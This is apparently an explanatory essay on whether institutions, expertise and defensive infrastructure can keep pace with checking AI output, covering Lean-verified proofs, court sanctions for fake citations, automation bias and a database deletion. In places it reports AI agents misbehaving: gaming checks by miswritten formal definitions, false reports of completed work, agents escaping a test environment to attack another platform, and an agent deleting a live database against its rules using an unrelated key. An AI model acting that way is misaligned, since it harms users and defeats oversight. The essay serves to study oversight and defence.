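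*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies these ideas to whole countries. Its example is an island that can build dikes to make floods rarer or store food to make them less damaging. With no dikes, the island floods every other year, so each pound of food for the flood year must be saved in a single dry year. With six-foot dikes, it floods every six years, so the island can save that pound over five dry years, a fifth of a pound in each. Prevention therefore makes it easier to prepare for a loss.

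A government that plans dikes and food storage separately may overlook that dikes reduce the cost of storing food. In the simplest version of Ihori and McGuire's model, an island can store food at a fair price and fully make up for its flood losses. A flood year is then no worse than a dry one, so dikes seem pointless and the island builds none, despite the saving on storage. Companies could make the same mistake if one department budgets for refunds and another chooses the AI model. The risk is greater when different organisations make these decisions, as often happens with AI. The developer decides how much to spend on reducing errors, while its customers pay for the backups and refunds.

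## Can institutions check AI work as fast as it is produced?

An institutional check is a routine, such as an audit, peer review or court hearing, that a profession or organisation uses to keep work reliable. It detects errors and makes someone responsible for them. It also makes people more careful, because they expect their errors to be caught. AI puts the most strain on detection, since it can produce work much faster than people can read it.

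Suppose a team of reviewers can read 5,000 items a day, which is every item it receives. If AI raises the number of items to 50,000, the team can read only a tenth of them. Suppose 2% of items contain a serious error and reviewers notice every error in what they read. The number of bad items that get through then rises from zero to 900 a day, even though the error rate hasn't changed. Halving the error rate would still let 450 through. To stop them all, the team would have to grow tenfold or check each item ten times faster, and how much faster checking can get depends on the field.

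### Mathematics

Mathematics is the most favourable case because a computer can do much of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a program to test whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Lean rejects the proof if any step fails, so a model can't get a faulty proof accepted by describing it confidently.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been one of the most famous open problems in theoretical computer science. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains the conjecture, roughly, as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even when a poor approximation would be enough.

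The proof came with a Lean version, so mathematicians could be confident in the result long before they understood it. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that humans had apparently yet to understand more than a few, if any, of OpenAI's new proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards a proof of the conjecture. She called part of the construction "alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

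OpenAI's models worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Human referees would have taken far longer to check them. If an expert needed 100 hours to referee each of the 722 papers, refereeing them all would take about 40 years of full-time work.

People still have to decide whether the formal statement given to Lean is the right one. For example, someone trying to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes might carelessly define "prime" to include every odd number. The proof would then be trivial, and Lean would accept it. An AI could write a faulty definition like this to make its work look successful, or because it misunderstood the question.

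A hurried reader could also easily assume that Lean has checked more than it has. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes a count of 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything.

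Even when the theorem is formalized correctly, the proof that Lean checked may differ from the proof in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a written proof can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is then proved, but the written argument could still be wrong. They report such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They also show that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. But this result concerns all possible texts, and a specialist can still check a particular definition.

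Many of the 722 papers had no such check. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a guide to part of the collection, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean versions "could have issues". Lean has also had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a checker accept a false proof. Xena recommends several tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by AI, but as of November nobody had run them systematically on OpenAI's release.

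People also have to settle who deserves credit. In Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls it highly unusual that OpenAI named only itself as the author. Quanta Magazine reports that rumours of the Unique Games proof had already led three computer scientists to rush out their own result.

Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but compares this to trusting an authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Someone who only wants to use a theorem may not mind relying on Lean. But people who understand a subject are the most likely to notice that a formal definition is wrong, so if a field stopped trying to understand its proofs, its proof checkers would eventually become less useful.

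### Courts

Law is a middle case, because some errors take seconds to find and others require an expert. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI made up, mostly legal citations. He had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin describes how two lawyers in a suit against an airline cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these citations, the two lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly for standing by the fake cases.

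Courts have an advantage over the reviewers in the example above. Many filings have an opponent with a strong reason to look for mistakes, so the number of checkers grows with the number of filings. The lawyer who signs a filing is also clearly responsible for it, whatever tool produced it.

But an opponent can't find every kind of error equally cheaply. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, lists what catches each kind:

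| Error | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A free online lookup |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks whether decisions still stand |
| The brief gives up a point it could have won | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Only the first of these is as easy to check as a proof in Lean. The last resembles the overselling Greenblatt describes, because the brief looks finished and contains nothing false. Hicks cites a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

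### Do the penalties work?

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed Charlotin's database in October 2026. Of 587 US entries involving lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction. Monetary penalties appeared in 158 entries, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. These sums include legal fees that lawyers had to pay to the other side as well as fines.

Some penalties go beyond money. In June 2026, a US appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing clients in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

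A $3,000 fine may not be enough on its own to make lawyers check their briefs. Suppose a lawyer can save $300 worth of time by not checking a brief, the brief has a 5% chance of containing a fake case, and the court catches half of all fakes. The expected fine is 0.05 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $75, so skipping the check still saves money. Suspension, embarrassment and the risk of harming a client probably do more to change behaviour. Courts have also given lawyers a reason to admit errors. Vaquill quotes two appeals courts that said they might have imposed lighter penalties if the lawyers had been more open.

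These incentives are weaker for people representing themselves, who account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries. They have no licence to lose, and some may not know how to look up a case.

### Are fake citations becoming less common?

New cases fell during 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of 19% over the three quarters. The fourth quarter had only 117 by late November. More lawyers were probably using AI over this period. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If courts were catching the same share of fakes as before, the number of fakes per AI-assisted filing fell faster than the number of new cases.

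Charlotin attributes the improvement mainly to better models and tools. If he is right, it is stronger evidence for fixing AI at the source than for relying on courts. Fear of sanctions may also have helped, but nobody has separated the two effects.

The decline may mean less than it appears to. Charlotin keeps finding older cases, so the latest figures will probably rise. His total grew by 150 between October 10 and November 23, more than all the cases listed for the fourth quarter. The decline also follows a steep climb. Vaquill counted 361 US entries involving lawyers in 2026 by mid-October, compared with 207 in all of 2025.

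Britain shows no clear decline in false AI citations. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker listed 76 confirmed or suspected cases in early September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 in late October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But his database covers only fakes that a court noticed and discussed, so it can't show how many courts missed. It also records invented cases much more reliably than real cases that a brief misuses. If models stop inventing cases but still misread real ones, the count will fall further while the errors that take more work to catch remain.

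People still need to check the output of specialised tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up documents before they answer.

### Peer review

Scientific publishing is harder to protect. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and an archive of biomedical articles. By a conservative estimate, the papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Such references rose sharply after researchers began to use language models widely, and they were more common in papers whose style suggested AI-assisted writing.

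Fake references are easy to find. The papers in the study averaged about 44 references each, and a computer can look up all of them. Yet Yin found that preprint servers' moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the fakes. This is likely because the check works only if someone has the job of running it, and nobody at the servers or journals has a strong incentive to look. A peer reviewer is usually an unpaid volunteer who gains nothing by checking references, whereas an opposing lawyer can win a case by exposing a fake citation.

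Besides wasting time, the invented references disproportionately credited men and scholars who were already prominent. Researchers or AI models that rely on these papers could repeat the fake references, making them look better established.

Journals could require authors to run an automatic reference check before submitting a paper, but reviewers would still have to judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion and whether an idea is new. These are the most important questions in peer review, and answering them can take an expert hours. AI helps authors write more papers but doesn't increase the number of experts available to review them.

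Reviewers can also use AI, which might help them keep up with the number of papers, but a reviewer who signs an AI-written review without reading the paper takes responsibility for a judgment they didn't make. The AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the AI that helped write the paper, as in the earlier model of layered checks. A more promising approach would be for AI to check the references, the arithmetic and whether the text matches the data, while the reviewer concentrates on the argument. Even then, the number of papers can grow faster than the number of people able to judge them.

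### How can limited reviewers cover more work?

Reviewers who can't read everything can inspect samples and return whole batches. Suppose the 50,000 daily items arrive in 100 batches of 500. The team can use its 5,000 readings to check 50 items from each batch, and return any batch in which it finds an error. A batch with 25 bad items has about a 93% chance of being returned. This lets the team cover more work with the same number of readings, because whoever produced a returned batch has to check the other 450 items.

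Sampling is much worse at catching rare errors. A batch with only five bad items has about a 41% chance of being sent back, so sampling can't guarantee that a particular medical report or bridge design is safe.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can make people check work that no reviewer will see. If skipping a check saves $50 and inspectors look at 10% of the work, the penalty for a bad item has to exceed $500 to make skipping unprofitable. If they look at 1%, it has to exceed $5,000. Fines don't deter a model, so the penalty has to fall on someone who can prevent the harm. A company that uses an agent can test its work, and the developer can retrain the agent. If only the company using the agent pays, the developer has less reason to fix the cause.

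Lawsuits work poorly for small, widespread harms. If an AI agent's false reports cost each of 10,000 customers $200, the total loss is $2 million, but hardly any customer would hire a lawyer to recover $200. Some would never find out why they lost the money. A joint lawsuit or a regulator can combine the claims, but only after someone notices the pattern.

Insurance can turn an uncertain future penalty into a premium a company pays now. An insurer can require tests before it offers cover and charge more for an AI agent that often fails. It also sees claims from many customers, so it may notice a recurring fault before any one of them does. But it can set a fair price only if it knows how often losses happen, and its claims data will leave out errors that nobody detects.

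AI errors are also harder to insure against when many companies use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will rarely get more than 20. If every company uses the same model and the errors all happen together, the insurer gets no claims in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve. It may therefore refuse to cover errors that hit many companies at once.

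### Outside auditors and incident reports

The White House said on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know exactly which standards to apply.

An auditor with good access could find that a company skipped a promised safety test, failed to monitor some of its models, or left unfavourable evidence out of a public report. METR's review of Anthropic is an encouraging precedent because METR saw evidence left out of the public version. But an auditor who examines a developer's procedures won't see whether the model told a particular customer the truth about a payroll program, so the customer still needs its own test.

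Auditors also need to check their own work. In June 2026, Hale reported that a publication by KPMG, one of the world's largest audit firms, contained many AI hallucinations (*A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, 2026). The publication was not an audit, but it shows that a firm that sells assurance can still miss errors that are easy to catch.

Incident reporting catches small failures that recur in many places, which audits tend to miss. If 100 companies each see an agent delete the wrong file once, each may treat it as bad luck. A shared record would show that the agent has a recurring fault, and the developer could then fix it for everyone.

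Charlotin's database already records AI errors in court filings, and one person could build it because courts publish their decisions. A company that finds a false report from its agent has no duty to disclose it in most cases, and may prefer to keep quiet. Even a compulsory reporting system would miss failures that nobody noticed. It would also need to record how many tasks the agents performed, since a rising number of incidents might only reflect rising use.

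### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. In its announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state attorney general's office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. The state also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

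California's case against OpenAI centres on a July attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped their internal test environment. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack predictable and only one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. The court has not yet decided whether the accusations are true.

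Bonta mainly stressed responsibility, saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." A successful case could make other developers more careful. A state can sue over a danger to the public without waiting for thousands of people to bring small claims, and it can use the courts to demand internal documents that a voluntary auditor might never see.

But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. States have the resources to bring only a few, and will tend to choose dramatic failures such as a break-in at another company. An agent that leaves a test out of its report is unlikely to attract an attorney general's attention, even if it does so a million times.

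### What large companies disclose

Most AI work takes place in companies that use models rather than develop them. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched for mentions of AI risks in public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, made up of the top 100 and a random sample of the next 900. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimated that the share for the top 1,000 was 62%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

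The companies that mentioned risks tended to name familiar ones, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, while only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Companies in the roles that experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to mention it.

These figures measure what companies say in public, so they can show that a company hasn't mentioned a risk, but not whether its checks work. A bank might test every agent thoroughly and never write about it, or publish a long statement and test nothing. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers because they weren't listed on a stock exchange when the researchers drew it.

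Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks and say what they are doing about each. They cite a UK rule that required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, after which those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Disclosure might have a similar effect on AI, but the UK companies could calculate their emissions from records such as fuel and electricity use. A company that has never sampled its AI agents' work has no comparable figure to publish.

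## Can people keep the expertise that checking requires?

Inspecting a sample of an AI agent's work is useful only if the inspector can recognise bad work. AI could weaken inspection in three ways. People may lose a skill because they stop practising it, and beginners may never acquire it because AI does the tasks they would have learned from. Both are called deskilling. Experts who keep the skill may still not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own evidence. Automation bias needs a different remedy from deskilling, since more practice won't help an expert who knows how to find an error but doesn't look for it.

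### Do experts lose skills they stop practising?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

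The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In examinations with AI, the rate was 25.3%, no better than before its introduction.

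A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each search took. The fall was largest at the centres with the highest initial rates, so some of it may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period. The doctors also knew when the AI was off. On average, they found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

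The speed of the fall is another reason to doubt that the doctors lost their skill. They averaged more than 27 years' experience, and Budzyń and colleagues think such doctors' skills are unlikely to change significantly in a short period. They suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, which would mean they still had the skill.

A later Norwegian trial fits this explanation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after its removal. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% with it, and 36.3%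 after its removal. The difference between the rates before AI and after its removal was not statistically significant in either group. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

However, the margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results a "reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues note that this study lasted three years, long enough for growing experience to hide a loss of skill.

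Even a temporary lapse in skill matters for people who check AI work, because most of them will keep using AI. A reviewer who uses AI in the morning and works without it in the afternoon is in the same position as the Polish doctors, not the Norwegian ones.

### Do beginners learn enough to check?

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous code. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

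The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and explain why. A person checking an agent's code needs this skill most. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

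Scores within the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
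| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who used the AI to understand the work scored about the same as, or better than, those who had no AI. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the stronger programmers may have been the ones who asked for explanations. The experiment covered a single session with one set of tools. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, because people using an agent don't have to think through each question they ask.

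Research on students suggests something similar. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford for the AI Hub for Education, identified 52 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect in a collection of 1,686. Being this selective seems wise, since an audit found serious flaws in research summaries that had all favoured AI in education (reported by Barshay in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, 2026).

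Walker and colleagues found that AI was more likely to help students learn when it explained material than when it did their work, although neither use helped consistently. In one experiment, US undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar technical topic with AI knew more about it than those who used traditional resources, both immediately and a week later. However, a study of an online maths platform found that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. They also did worse on the easily pasted kind, relative to the graph problems, in supervised tests.

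Most of the new studies took place in universities rather than schools, and they don't show whether the effects last. They therefore provide little evidence about expertise that takes a decade to build.

At work, beginners may also get fewer chances to learn from other people. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), which is based on programmers' own accounts, suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant as programmers trust AI more. AI also lets people attempt work they couldn't do before, as 36.9% of developers described in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft. People usually struggle to check work they couldn't have done themselves.

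### Do experts use the skill they have?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

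Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the doctors given flawed advice scored an average of about 28 points lower on the other three.

The training didn't make these doctors immune, but Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

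Sánchez also reviews an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. Expertise helped, but the experts still followed many wrong suggestions. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of a system in clinical use. Rarer errors might do less harm overall, but they could also lead readers to trust the suggestions more.

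A mistake is even harder to notice when the AI fails to mention a problem. In another experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI failed to mark fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the task resembles checking an agent's report that leaves out a skipped test, because reviewers focus on what the report mentions.

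People defer to other people too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to verify. Experts may therefore be least likely to use their own judgment on the hard-to-check work where Greenblatt saw the most overselling.

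### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* tested this with 240 trainee teachers. One group judged teaching scenarios before seeing AI recommendations, another saw the recommendations first, and a third had no AI. Half the recommendations were misleading, and they misled fewer people in the group that judged first than in the group that saw them first. The group that judged first also had a chance to review their answers, so the order alone may not explain the benefit.

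This approach seems to work better than having the AI explain itself. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. But it also cites a study of 373 people in which three ways of interrupting automatic acceptance failed to reduce bias in judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Judging first may not help people learn, either. Walker and colleagues describe a study that found no significant learning benefit from making US university students attempt a task before using AI.

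People who decide before seeing an AI's answer may reject good advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people first decided whether faces matched, and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They kept their correct answer 84% of the time when the AI was wrong, but they also kept their wrong answer 41% of the time when the AI was right.

Suppose these rates hold elsewhere, and the AI is right in a share q of disagreements. People then end up with the right answer in a share

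0.84(1 − q) + 0.59q

of those cases. If they always accepted the AI's answer, they would be right in a share q. Independent judgment does better only when q is below about 67%. When the AI is right in 90% of disagreements, people who judge this way are right in about 62%.

Doctors can waste good advice in the same way. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on difficult diagnostic cases. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of doctors without it. Ignoring good advice probably does more harm with today's stronger models.

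An organisation can reduce this drawback by using the AI's answer for routine decisions and having experts independently judge a random sample to find out how often the AI is wrong.

### Working without AI

Regular work without AI gives people practice and shows their employer whether they can still do the job. Airlines have long faced the risk that pilots will lose manual flying skills, because autopilots control most of a typical flight. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to keep flying passengers. In 2013, after finding an increase in manual handling errors, the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand more often when conditions allow. Requirements like the 90-day rule guarantee some practice, but they don't show how much is enough.

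A software company could require its reviewers to check a few programs without AI every month. But a reviewer who misses an error may never find out, whereas pilots usually know at once if they land badly. Practice for reviewers therefore works best with planted errors, so that someone can tell them what they missed. The medical experiments used planted errors to measure deference, but did not test whether such practice makes people better at finding errors later.

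Any rule against using AI also needs enforcement. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with more explicit instructions, about 25% still did. The researchers eventually relied on screen recordings to make sure people complied.

The biggest drawback of having people do some work without AI may be worse results where AI does the job better. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and cut the reading workload by 44%, according to Sánchez. If a programme for 100,000 women read 5% of its scans without AI, it would probably find about seven fewer cancers. That would be a real loss to patients, though not necessarily seven deaths, because the trial didn't measure deaths or how many of the detected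 cancers would never have caused harm.

Radiologists could avoid most of this loss by reading some scans on their own before running the AI on them. The practice would take extra time, but the AI could still find cancers they had missed. This is harder with colonoscopy, because looking again may require a second examination.

Employers also have little incentive to pay for practice. They lose working time immediately, while much of the benefit comes years later and may go to a competitor that hires the people they trained. Professional bodies could spread the loss across employers by requiring everyone in a field to pass a test without AI.

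### Could expertise disappear before anyone notices?

The strategic argument for protecting expertise is that it takes years to build, and its loss may not show until it is too late to replace it. Suppose experts in a field train for 10 years and then work for 30, with one-thirtieth retiring each year. Suppose also that, starting this year, beginners rely on AI and never become experts. The number of experts stays the same for the first 10 years, because people already in training replace everyone who retires, and then starts to fall.

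After 16 years, a fifth of the field's experts are missing. If people notice the shortage only then and restore proper training immediately, the first new experts still arrive in year 26, when more than half are missing.

This delay depends on nobody testing the beginners. Shen and Tamkin found a gap in less than an hour and a half. If the field tested its first-year trainees without AI, it would have about nine years to change their training before the number of experts fell. Sánchez proposes auditing doctors' competence without AI, but presents this as an idea that still needs testing. These audits would cost far less than rebuilding a profession.

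A more basic objection is that societies have safely given up many skills. Edutopia's *Powerful Studies to Read on Artificial Intelligence* observes that writing did not weaken memory and calculators did not destroy mathematics. Most people who can't do long division have lost little, because calculators are reliable and their makers can test them against known answers. People can also spot an absurd total without knowing how to calculate the right one.

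Losing a skill is more dangerous when people need it to check the machine that replaced it, because they also lose evidence that the machine is failing. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious errors a month and reviewers catch 80. If the reviewers' skill declines until they catch only 40, recorded errors fall by half. Managers might conclude that the agent has improved and reduce the number of reviewers, although errors reaching customers have tripled from 20 to 60. Managers would be more likely to make this mistake if the agent had learned to make its work look successful.

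The argument doesn't justify preserving every skill that AI replaces. People can stop checking individual steps in a formal proof if Lean checks them reliably and some people can still judge the definitions. Better models also reduce the skill that checking requires. If an agent accurately reports which tests it skipped, a less experienced reviewer knows which ones to run.

Not everyone in a field needs to remain an expert. Estimating an agent's error rate takes a few hundred careful checks, whether the agent produces ten thousand reports or ten million. A fairly small group could do this and keep its skills through regular work without AI. It couldn't catch every bad report, but it could warn everyone else when the agent was becoming less reliable. Recruiting new members would be difficult, because people need years of ordinary work to become experts, and employers may already have given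 that work to AI.

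## What can defensive infrastructure stop, and what does it cost?

Defensive infrastructure consists of technical systems and routines that give a failure fewer ways to start, slow its spread or make it easier to undo. It is attractive where skilled reviewers are scarce, because a spending limit on an AI agent, for example, works even if nobody in the company can judge the agent's decisions. Engineers designed much of it to stop attackers, and some of it does little against an agent that is merely careless.

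| Defence | How it helps | Against a careless agent | Against an attacker using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched software | Fewer openings | A little | Yes |
| Limited permissions | Fewer openings | Yes | Yes |
| Separated systems | Slower spread | Yes | Yes |
| Transaction limits and trading halts | Slower spread | Yes | Partly, because attackers can stay under a limit |
| Backups and reversible actions | Faster recovery | Yes, if someone notices in time | Partly, because they can't take back stolen secrets |
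| Manual fallback | Faster recovery | Yes | Yes |

Patches remove flaws from software, but careless agents seldom need a security flaw to do damage, because their users have already given them access. Patches matter more when an agent tries to get around an obstacle, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped their test environment in July. Limited permissions help in both cases. An agent that can read customer records but not change them won't corrupt them, whatever it is trying to do.

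Transaction limits cap the loss from a failure that nobody has noticed yet. If an agent can spend at most $500 an hour and someone notices a fault after six hours, the company loses at most $3,000. An attacker who knows the limit can get around it by making small payments from many accounts, but a careless agent has no reason to. US stock exchanges similarly pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. The pause would work equally well if thousands of trading agents had caused the fall by reacting to the same false report, but it also delays people with good reasons to trade.

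Manual fallback means being able to carry on without the system, as when a hospital admits patients on paper. It depends on staff who still know how to work that way.

All of these defences target an agent's actions, but much everyday misbehaviour is false reporting. An agent that claims to have reviewed 221 files but opened only 100 has not exceeded a limit or deleted anything, so these defences would not stop it.

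### An agent deletes a company's database

On April 24, 2026, the popular coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent was working in a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with its login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found the key it needed in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions. The agent guessed that the volume belonged only to the test copy, but it held the live data and Railway's ordinary backups.

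On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by Monday, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

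| Measure | What it could have done | Was it in place? |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules against destructive commands | Prevented the deletion | Yes, but the agent broke them |
| A key that could manage only web addresses | Prevented the deletion | No |
| Approval by a person, outside the agent's control | Prevented the deletion | No |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | Contained the damage, since PocketOS could have cancelled it | Only for deletions through Railway's dashboard |
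| Backups stored somewhere else | Repaired the damage | Yes, but Crane waited days to learn that the data was recoverable |

Crane says Railway gave every key full power. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower keys existed, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Most of the narrower keys he describes are limited by project or environment, so a key for the live system's web addresses might still have been able to delete the live database unless it was also limited by type of action, as Crane wants.

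Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to all deletions, however they are made. This costs little, mainly two more days of storage. Human approval takes more effort, and people who receive too many requests may approve them without reading. If a company's agents take 5,000 actions a day and 1% are irreversible, requiring approval only for those reduces the number of requests from 5,000 a day to 50. The delay also makes some of those 50 actions reversible.

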